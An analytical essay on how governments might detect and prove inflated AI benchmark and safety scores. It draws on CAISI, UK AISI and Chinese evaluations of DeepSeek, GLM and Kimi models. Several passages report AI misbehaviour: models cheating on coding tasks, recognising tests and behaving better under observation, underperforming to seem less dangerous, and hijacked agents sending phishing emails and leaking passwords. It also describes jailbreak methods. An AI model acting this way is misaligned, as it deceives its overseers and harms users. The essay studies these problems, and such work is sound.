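CAISI described two of its nine tests as held out. One was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't publish. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. The public test in CAISI's suite most similar to PortBench is SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model fixes reported problems in real software projects.

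The table below compares scores on the two coding tests. The last column gives DeepSeek's excess gap, which is DeepSeek's gap minus that of the reference model in that row. Scores are rounded percentages, and gaps are in percentage points. The first four rows come from the May report, and the others come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a model from another Chinese company.

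| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Gap | DeepSeek's excess gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 | n/a |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 61 | 26 | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 | 33 | −3 |

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro alongside three American models. V4 Pro has an excess gap against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but none against GPT-5.4 mini. Someone could therefore cite CAISI's figures accurately either to accuse DeepSeek of test gaming (27 points) or to defend it (−2), depending on the comparison model.

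Chance explains some of the spread. The standard errors in CAISI's July report imply a margin of error of about 13 points for the excess against GPT-5.5, so that excess is very unlikely to be luck. CAISI gave no standard errors for Opus 4.6, but if they are like those for Opus 4.8, the 11-point excess against Opus 4.6 has a margin of about 15 points and could easily be luck.

Opus 4.8 fell 26 points between the two tests, 23 more than GPT-5.5 did, and that difference is also too large to be luck. If DeepSeek's larger drop than GPT-5.5's were evidence that DeepSeek had gamed SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4.8's would be nearly as good evidence against Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at rewriting programs in other languages.

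The method of Dekoninck and colleagues predicts a model's public score from its score on the fresh test, which handles this better than subtracting one model's gap. When the five American models' scores are sorted on each test and paired by rank, 41% on PortBench corresponds to 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, and 60% corresponds to 79%. DeepSeek scored 44% on PortBench, and interpolating linearly between those two points predicts a public score of 74%. That is the score it got, so its excess gap is about zero. For GLM-5.2, the same calculation gives an excess of about 2 points, well within the noise.

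This estimate is rough because the prediction depends almost entirely on GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model in the table close to DeepSeek's level on PortBench. OpenAI also considers SWE-Bench Verified contaminated, and if GPT-5.4 mini's public score is inflated, the comparison wouldn't reveal a similar amount of inflation in DeepSeek's. The figures therefore provide no evidence that DeepSeek's score is more inflated than its American competitors' scores, but they can't rule out inflation that all of them share.

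### How far the result can be trusted

PortBench is not a fresh parallel test set for SWE-Bench Verified, because the two measure different skills. SWE-Bench Verified involves fixing faults in large existing projects, while PortBench involves rewriting small programs from scratch. A model trained mostly on the first kind of task would score higher on SWE-Bench Verified even if its developer never trained it on the test questions.

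CAISI's test conditions may also have lowered DeepSeek's scores more than other developers'. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 73.6% for V4 Pro, 7 points below the 80.6% that DeepSeek reported. For Opus 4.6, CAISI measured about 79%, closer to the 80.8% in DeepSeek's table. CAISI notes that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, the software around the model and the limit on how much text the model may process. If V4 Pro needs more text than Opus 4.6 to finish a task, a fixed limit would lower its score more, on PortBench as well. Instructions can matter a lot even on simple questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommends.

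The different choice of tests explains much of the contrast between the two suites. Seven of CAISI's nine tests do not appear in DeepSeek's paper. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of them, three in mathematics and one in science, and clearly lower on the other three: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges. Across the full table, V4 Pro keeps up on short questions with definite answers and falls behind on abstract puzzles and long tasks. This could be because short questions are easier to train towards, or because DeepSeek is better at them. CAISI's chart comparing the two suites shows, on CAISI's side, tests on which DeepSeek lags, so the chart alone could give the impression that DeepSeek does badly on everything it didn't choose to report.

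Outsiders can't settle this by repeating the tests. PortBench is private, and in May CAISI said only that it would describe the benchmark in depth later. But the independent ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so DeepSeek or the Chinese government could ask it to check that score without relying on the American government.

Some developers may have had more access to the hidden questions than others. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers, so DeepSeek never received the questions. CAISI reached the American models through online services, which gave outside companies a chance to record the questions. The ARC-AGI-2 set is called "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen it. There is no evidence that any American developer trained on these questions, but if one had, DeepSeek's excess gap would look larger than it should.

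Several of CAISI's choices make the result more credible. It fixed its suite of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't keep only the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check that it was running the model properly, it also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, getting about 90% where DeepSeek had reported 90.1%. This makes a faulty installation unlikely, though a question-and-answer test can't show whether CAISI's software for long tasks suited the model. CAISI also published the full table, without which nobody could have calculated the excess gaps.

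CAISI reported that DeepSeek's model scored better on DeepSeek's tests than on CAISI's own, but it gave no cause and did not accuse DeepSeek of gaming. It called its two held-out tests "uncontaminated", which might lead readers to suspect the other tests. In July it came a little closer to an accusation. Z.ai had claimed that the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated test (PortBench), but it didn't say that Z.ai had trained on public questions. CAISI has also published an analysis of how AI models cheat in tests where they act as agents, but that concerns a model's behaviour during a test, not what its developer did in training.

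### Safety and security results

CAISI has also tested the safety of Chinese models, but it compares them with American models on the same questions. It does not compare a model's published score with its score on fresh questions, so these tests do not measure the gap between the two.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 covered three older models and 19 tests, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, while the American reference models answered 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model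 were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow such instructions, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and leaked passwords.

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain differences this large, but the presentation was political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the Commerce Department would have published the opposite finding as readily.

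The later GLM-5.2 assessment was more detailed, and its results were more mixed. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model. It used one set of cases to choose the best attack for each model and scenario, then measured that attack's success on another set so that a lucky pick wouldn't inflate the result. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but some attacks worked when CAISI used software to search for new ones tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

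A gap between the success rates of public and new attacks is weak evidence that Z.ai trained its model on the published attacks. An attack designed for a particular model should work better than one taken from the internet, so one would expect a gap even without such training. The gap is still useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy the model.

CAISI also wrote 30 private requests for help with cyberattacks, all clearly malicious. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to write working attack code and contained no openly malicious wording. The model may have learned to recognise malicious wording rather than dangerous work. Anthropic's experiments on imitation test cases suggest that narrow safety training could have this effect. However, security researchers write attack code for legitimate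 reasons, so it isn't clear that the model should have refused. With only 30 requests, the margin of error on a refusal rate can also be as much as 18 percentage points.

On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Part of the gap with the American models may come from the setup. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without any added filters, as someone who downloaded them would run them. Both choices are realistic, but they mean the test compared filtered services with bare models. CAISI warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on safety. CAISI's December 2025 report on the earlier Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking covered ability and censorship but had no such safeguards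 test. CAISI found that the model was much more likely to repeat Communist Party positions in Chinese than in English.

### Often there is no published score to check

Z.ai published no results of its own on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's private test results could not be compared with the developer's. Leading Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of them released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

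The developers may have tested more than they published, and services offered to the public in China must pass the state's pre-release examination. The 3.6% figure is based on a count of releases, in which a minor variant has the same weight as a flagship model, so the share of widely used models with a published result could be higher or lower. For at least 96% of these releases, a foreign government with a perfect private safety test could show that a model was unsafe, but not that its developer had inflated a published safety score, because there is no published score to compare with the government's result.

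### Two governments test Kimi K3

The most relevant later case is a joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their preliminary results a week later. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's hacking ability and whether its safeguards prevent misuse.

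One of the tests, ExploitBench, is public. It gives a model 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

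The institutes said that they used both public and private tests, so the simulated network is presumably the private one. If so, Kimi K3 trailed by 44 points on the public test, ExploitBench, and by about 36% of the steps on the private one. An inflated ExploitBench score would tend to put Kimi K3 closer to its rivals there than on the private test. The two measures are too different for a precise comparison, but nothing in them suggests that Moonshot trained towards ExploitBench.

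Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot's claims at launch were about ability, so again there was no matching safety score to compare with this result.

The report also shows how much a score can change between government tests. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint test, compared with 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The difference is somewhat larger than CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points for the earlier score would suggest. The institutes may have changed their settings, or the standard error may leave out some of the variation between runs. Either way, a gap of 2 or 3 points is too small to be worth disputing.

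A test result is harder to dismiss as propaganda when two governments produce it jointly, because both would have to go along with any distortion. China may give a joint American and British result less weight, since Britain is a close American ally. A joint test that included an institute from a country friendly to China would be more persuasive in China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese model release. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) published a translation of the CNAS report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), in which its editors warn that the report doesn't represent objective fact. Three days would be enough to run a private test that already exists, but not to write matched questions, choose reference models and investigate an odd result.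 Kimi K3's assessment took seven days and was still preliminary.

CNAS also cites public scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where it says the leading Chinese models are only 5 to 10 points behind GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Americans who argue that Chinese AI is dangerous can point to high public scores, and those who argue that it is inferior, as Lutnick does, can point to low private ones. Neither group has a strong interest in finding out how much of the gap between public and private scores is inflation.

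### Chinese replies

China's government has responded mainly to a different accusation, that Chinese companies distil American models by training their own models on the American models' answers. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry rejected this charge against Moonshot and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary in Georgetown CSET's translation of the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). In September, after American agencies issued an advisory on distillation, the ministry called the claims groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

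These statements don't address CAISI's scores, and distillation is separate from test gaming, because a model could learn a great deal from a rival's answers and still do equally well on public and private questions. But they suggest how China would probably respond to an accusation of gaming. The state-run Global Times published *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) the day before the joint test of Kimi K3. The article cited evaluations that put the model's overall intelligence close to that of the best closed models, and quoted a Chinese trade researcher who attributed American complaints to anxiety about China's progress.

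American companies have also objected to a foreign government's tests. In August 2026 the state news agency Xinhua covered UK AISI's finding that AI agents had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (张家伟, 2026) reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies replied that the test conditions did not reflect normal use. The headline singled out American models, but the article fairly explained that the testers had opened internet access and switched off some safeguards, and that no real harm had resulted. DeepSeek could make a similar objection to CAISI's tests, which also ran its model without the filters that its own service may have.

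### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations also test foreign models, though their published work has looked for weaknesses, not inflated scores. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed the safety of about 20 Chinese and Western models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, judged in his newsletter Import AI that the laboratory's findings closely resembled those of Western laboratories. If researchers in rival countries get similar results from their own tests, those results are unlikely to be due to either side's politics. Comparing results in this way is a less direct check than exchanging hidden questions, but it requires no agreement between the governments.

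In July 2026 a Chinese data company and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 dangerous questions about science and technology. 沈春蕾 (2026) described the results in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, an article in the newspaper China Science Daily. The models gave harmful answers to 7.6% of direct requests. When the testers put the requests inside an invented scenario and added examples of the answers they wanted, the rate rose to 53.8%, and 21 of the 38 models refused fewer than half of the requests.

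The 46-point difference is very large, and it appeared in a test that covered both countries' models. A government that published only the plain requests, then tested a rival's models on the disguised ones, could produce a similar gap at will. The defence against an accusation based on that gap would be to show that the testing government's own models fell just as far. The newspaper's account doesn't give separate figures for Chinese and foreign models, although the testers compared the two groups.

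The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's testing may be that of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank. It published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, according to the newsletter ChinAI, which later covered a new round for 2026. A Chinese institute checking American safety claims would have more published scores to work with than CAISI has had, because American developers commonly release safety results with their leading models. But most of those models are closed, so the institute would have to send its hidden questions to the company it was checking, whereas CAISI could test DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek seeing the questions.

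Testers in both countries face evaluation awareness. The firm Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being tested, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026). *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), reports that DeepSeek models showed awareness of being tested 77% to 95% of the time when the test had an obvious safety conflict, and 25% to 67% of the time when testers disguised the task as ordinary engineering or research. The same article cites an audit in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples. The methods differ too much to rank the countries' models.

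A government comparing a rival's public and private safety scores would need to do more than keep the private questions secret, because the model might still recognise that it was being tested. Disguising the private test as ordinary work would help, but a gap between the two scores would then partly measure how well the model recognises tests, an ability its developer may never have intended to teach it.

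## Whether a gap can support an accusation between states

CAISI did not accuse DeepSeek or the Chinese government of test gaming. A state that accused another of gaming a safety score would have to make three claims, each open to reasonable dispute: that the score was inflated, that the developer inflated it on purpose, and that the government was responsible.

### From the gap to inflation

The accuser has a strong case if it wrote its fresh questions by the original recipe, kept them private and gave them to a dozen other models under the same settings. If the other models do about equally well on both tests and the suspect model drops by 15 points, neither bad luck nor harder questions in general can explain much of the drop, because every model answered the same questions. Control classrooms provided the same comparison in Chicago's 2002 retest. The method also did well at recovering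 the score inflation that Dekoninck's team had deliberately introduced.

The defence can reply that this record comes from tests of ability, not refusal, and that changing only the reference model shifted DeepSeek's excess gap by almost 30 points.

Choosing reference models is even harder between states. If the accuser uses only its own country's models, an innocent difference, such as less English in the training text, may look like inflation. If it uses only models from the accused country, it may miss inflation they all share, for instance because they all prepared for the same compulsory exam. The accuser could publish the excess gap against each group. An excess that appears only against the accuser's own models could come from either an innocent difference or shared inflation.

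### From inflation to intent

Accidental contamination should affect any test whose questions people have copied onto the web, while deliberate gaming should be concentrated on the tests that carry rewards. In Chicago, for example, signs of cheating rose only in the subject that counted towards probation. An accuser could look for the same pattern in AI. Suppose four public safety tests are about equally old and well known, and an agreement between two states counts only two of them. Accidental contamination should inflate all four scores by similar amounts. Inflation on only the two that count would be hard to explain as accidental, and harder still if it began with the first model trained after the agreement took effect.

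This pattern is probably the best evidence of intent that scores alone could provide, but a developer can produce it without cheating. It may run only the two official tests each week and keep whichever version of the model scores best on them. It may also have trained on published harmful requests, which is ordinary safety work unless the developer misrepresents the resulting score. A gap doesn't show what anyone knew, so investigators in the Chicago and Volkswagen cases needed other evidence.

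### From intent to the state

The UN International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out the usual rules on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. A state is not normally responsible for what a private company does, but it is if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the company's conduct as its own.

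A government that certifies AI models comes closer to adopting their scores as its own than one that leaves testing to companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank that tests Chinese models, invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If Beijing offered such a certificate as proof that a model met an international standard, it could hardly claim later that the score was a private matter. A state that had promised to check its companies' figures would also be responsible for failing to do so, whoever had inflated them.

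The accuser might also cite the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain couldn't prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines. The court accepted circumstantial evidence partly because Britain couldn't investigate on Albanian territory, and the accuser in a dispute over AI training would face the same problem. However, the court required the inferences to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

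A government can watch a strait more easily than a training run. No regulator could have followed what went into all the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted. Chinese developers also compete with one another, so each has a motive to inflate its scores without any encouragement from the state. Any standard the accuser proposes will also apply to its own companies, so if governments must answer for every suspicious gap in their companies' scores, Washington would have to answer for gaps in American ones.

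States could avoid the arguments about intent and responsibility by promising that the safety scores they report will not exceed scores on fresh questions by more than an agreed number of points, after correction for difficulty. A larger gap would be a breach whatever its cause. Honest developers would sometimes break such a rule by accident, so the penalty would have to be mild, such as withdrawing the score and testing again. The two sides would still have to agree on how to measure the gap.

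### An invented example

How much a gap raises an accuser's suspicion depends on how often honest developers show one too. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a state starts with a 20% suspicion that a developer gamed a safety test, and believes that a large gap appears in 60% of gamed cases and 15% of honest ones. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, is 60/15, or 4. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, of which 200 involve gaming. Its second row assumes that correcting for difficulty cuts the rate of large gaps in honest cases to 5%, and its last row uses the uncorrected rates.

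| Observation | Gamed cases | Honest cases | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | 120 | 120 | 4 | 50% |
| Large gap after correction for difficulty | 120 | 40 | 12 | 75% |
| No large gap | 80 | 680 | 0.47 | 11% |

The correction raises the suspicion from 50% to 75% because it removes 80 honest developers from the list of suspects. The example assumes that it removes no guilty ones, but it may remove many, as it did in the *CleanScore* simulations. If the correction also reduced the share of gamed cases with a visible gap from 60% to 20%, the likelihood ratio would be 20/5, or 4 again, and the suspicion would stay at 50%. An accuser therefore needs to publish the shares of both gamed and honest cases that still show a gap after the correction.

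Correcting for difficulty also can't remove gaps that arise because the test got into an honest developer's training data by accident. Suppose this happened to a quarter of honest developers and produced a large gap as often as gaming does. Then 15% of honest cases would show a gap however well the accuser had measured difficulty, and the likelihood ratio could not exceed 4. The 5% rate requires accidents in no more than one honest case in twelve, which looks optimistic given how many close copies of test questions Spiesberger's team found in filtered training data.

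Gaps in three models from one developer may be little stronger as evidence than a gap in one, because the models share much of their training data and tend to do badly on the same questions. If each gap has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying the ratios gives 64, which would raise a 20% suspicion to 94%, but multiplying is valid only if the gaps are independent.

A state's conclusion depends as much on its starting suspicion as on the test. If a corrected gap has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of gaming, an ally of the accused who thought gaming 5% likely should now think it 39% likely, while a rival who thought it 50% likely should now think it 92% likely, and both have reasoned correctly. They can at least agree on the likelihood ratio before anyone runs the test, for example by estimating it from models that independent researchers have deliberately contaminated.

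The 75% in the table is the probability that the developer gamed the test. If there is a 40% chance that the government is responsible when a developer games a test, the probability that the government is responsible in this case is 30%.

### Why a missing gap clears no one

Finding no gap lowers the probability of gaming only to 11%, because the model does equally well on both tests in 80 of the 200 gamed cases. One reason may be that the accused state already had the fresh questions, either because it recorded them during an earlier test or because they had become public, as GSM1k was due to become.

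The developer may also have trained broadly enough to cover the fresh questions without seeing them, as happened when Olmo 3 trained on half of MuSR. A safety equivalent would be a model that refuses any request phrased like the official ones but complies when the same request is phrased differently.

A small or noisy test can also miss a real gap, the same problem Shihab and colleagues found in searches for memorized text. An honest developer therefore can't clear itself of suspicion by taking more tests of the same kind. Each pass is weaker evidence than the one before, because anything that hid gaming from the first test would probably hide it from the next.

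### Models that recognise tests

The model may also recognise both tests as tests and behave well on each. In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore-based company that evaluates AI safety, reported that Chinese models were catching up with American ones at recognising tests. Its founders used a public test developed by Anthropic, in which fictional scenarios threaten a model's goals or continued operation. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months. According to Constantin, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly 80%.

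Some of this may be contamination, because the test is famous and a model may have seen it in training. But the trend appears in more than one test and more than one country. 新智元 reports that in Apollo Research's audits, GPT-6 Astra said it suspected a test about one and a half times as often as its predecessor did.

Models can also tell tests from real use when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked whether each record was a test. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors.

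The study measured whether models can recognise tests but not whether they act on it, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that someone was testing them. In a third study, models trained on documents describing how tests work got better safety scores without ever mentioning a test. Knowledge of tests may therefore have affected a model's score even if the model never mentions being tested.

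A tentative result from November 2026 suggests that acting on awareness of being tested may be new. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a coding task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on the work, and this comparison used a single task.

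If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, its gap depends on how test-like each set of questions is:

gap from recognition = (share of public questions recognised − share of fresh questions recognised) × (score when it recognises a test − score when it doesn't)

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 80% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the public questions but only 30% of the fresh ones, which the tester has disguised as ordinary work, it will score 93.5% on the public set and 84.5% on the fresh set. This 9-point gap could appear even if the developer never trained on the public questions. If the model recognises 90% of both sets, the gap is zero, although the model would still refuse only 80% of harmful requests from ordinary users. These figures are invented, but the recognition rates are within the ranges that 新智元 gives for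 DeepSeek models on obvious and disguised tests.

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that underperform on ability tests to seem less dangerous. In that case, the warning sign would be a higher score on the fresh test than on the public one.

An accuser could measure how easily models recognise each of its two tests as a test and use only pairs that match. The tools of Li and colleagues can score individual benchmarks this way. But questions that reveal one model's awareness of being tested may work little better than chance on another. The source of the real conversations also matters. When six models judged conversations written by various models, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A Chinese developer could reasonably ask which company's conversations the American tester had used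 as its standard for real use.

### Secret questions and a sceptical defendant

The accuser has to keep its questions secret, or the next model may train on them. The accused then has to take the accuser's word that the questions were fair. A low score could come from ambiguous requests, clumsy translation or a marking program that counts a polite refusal in Chinese as an answer.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping test questions secret while making the test's design public, and cite the SAT and NIST's face-recognition tests as examples. NIST withholds its test images from the companies, often even after testing ends, and runs every company's program on the same data. It publishes its protocols and results, including analyses of errors and of bias between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues attribute the industry's trust partly to NIST being a government body with no commercial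 stake. But Beijing would trust CAISI less because it is part of NIST, a US government body.

A public design also can't show how the tester selected its questions. A government could write 5,000 requests that all fit the published description, run a rival's open-weight model on them in private and keep the 1,000 the model handled worst. The model would do badly on this set even if its developer had never seen a public test.

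A tester can prevent some of this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the questions before testing. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can find a second file with the same hash in any practical amount of time. The accuser would put the questions, the marking rules, the list of reference models and the threshold for a suspicious gap into one file and publish its hash. After the dispute it would release the file, and the accused could recalculate the hash to confirm that nothing had changed.

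The hash shows that the test file hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that the accuser chose fair questions. To rule out the accuser picking questions that the rival's model gets wrong, it would have to publish the hash before the rival releases the model. It would also have to register every hash it publishes, because otherwise it could prepare 20 tests and reveal only the most damaging one. The hash doesn't prove that the accuser ran the model properly either, though if the model is open-weight, the accused can repeat the run once it has the questions.

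A test can't be reused once its questions are released. Good questions are expensive to write, as the makers of GSM1k found, and a state that had to release a test after every accusation would run out of them. It could instead hash each question separately and let the accused pick a random sample to inspect. If a tenth of 1,000 questions were unfair, a sample of 50 would miss all the unfair ones about once in 200 times. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar method for another purpose, in which inspectors pick at random from hashes of a company's data.

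A list of harmful requests that a widely used model will answer would help people misuse it, which is another objection to releasing the questions from safety tests. The accuser could show the sample to the accused government in confidence, but then outsiders could not judge who was right.

The two governments could instead build the test together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they design an AI system to evaluate each other's models in a data centre both trust, so that neither has to let in the other's inspectors. Both would then have reason to believe the result, but both would also know what kind of questions to expect and could train their models for them.

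### How developers respond once someone watches the gap

Every likelihood ratio so far holds only if developers behave as they did before anyone checked. Edward Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) examines how people respond when they know how they will be tested. It compares announcing exam questions to announcing where the police are. Drivers will slow down there and speed everywhere else. Keeping the locations secret makes them slow down on every road, but only if the expected fine is large enough.

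Keeping police locations secret deters speeding only if the expected fine is more than speeding is worth to the driver. Suppose the police can watch 10 of 100 roads, the fine is $100, and speeding on a road is worth $5 to a driver. If the locations are secret, the expected fine on each road is $10, so the driver obeys the limit everywhere. If speeding is worth $20, the driver speeds everywhere. Announcing the locations would then make the driver slow down on those 10 roads. Lazear concluded that secrecy is better for people who respond strongly to the incentive, and that an announced test is better for those who would otherwise give up.

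For safety tests, this implies that a published list is sensible when penalties are weak or safety work is expensive, because the developer will at least fix the faults on the list. China's exam for AI services, whose question banks a company may know in advance, makes some sense as a policy of this kind. A secret test is better when the developer has a lot to lose. Only a secret test gives much evidence about how a system handles requests outside the test, so a regulator may need a published list to improve behaviour and a secret test to measure it.

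Drivers in Lazear's model can't fake their speed. *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022), by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta, models candidates who can secretly alter what a test measures, at a cost, and a tester who knows this. The best test sets its pass mark above the real standard, and good candidates cheat a little to reach it. The test also gives candidates below the standard some chance of passing, so that faking their way up to the pass mark isn't worth the cost.

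If AI testing worked like this, developers of safe models would inflate their scores too, so a gap would be a poor way to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. For example, if 60% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones showed a large gap, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and finding such a gap would raise the probability that a model was unsafe from 20% to only 27%.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also found that a tester who can sometimes detect falsification should use that ability to mark results down. Similarly, a state that sees a suspicious gap in an AI model's scores could stop relying on the public score and use the fresh one. It would not need to prove intent or state responsibility, and the developer would lose whatever it hoped to gain from the inflated score.

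Truong and colleagues review other models of secret tests. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the tester announces that it will pick at random between two ways of weighting the results, so a cautious candidate has to prepare for both. A government could announce several families of safety test and draw one by lot after the AI model's release. In other models, secrecy can fail because candidates who share their results can work out much of the hidden test. Several companies in one country could do this with their government's help. Secrecy can also make a test less accurate when the tester doesn't know what the candidates believe about it.

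A developer that expects its gap to be checked could train on many variations of the public questions, which would also raise its scores on fresh ones. Suppose that in the invented example this reduced the share of gamed cases with a visible gap from 60% to 20%, while the share of honest cases with one was 5%. Finding no gap would then lower a 20% suspicion of gaming only to 17%. A developer could also make its model deliberately answer a few public requests badly, so that its public score fell from 99% to just above a 95% pass mark and the gap shrank by almost 4 points.

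The easiest way for a developer to avoid showing a gap is to publish no safety score at all. Most Chinese releases already have none, so a rule that punished gaps without requiring publication would favour the developers who disclose least.

### What arms control does with an anomaly

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a procedure for ambiguous evidence. A worldwide network of sensors records seismic waves, sound waves and radioactive traces, and all member states can see the data. A state that notices a suspicious signal can ask the suspected state for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve. The inspectors gather facts, and the member states decide how to respond. The treaty has not come into force, so no such inspection has taken place,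 but the sensor network already operates.

In August 1997, American officials suspected that a seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya was a nuclear explosion. Further analysis placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and pointed to an earthquake. The original signal justified a closer look, but it would not have justified declaring a violation.

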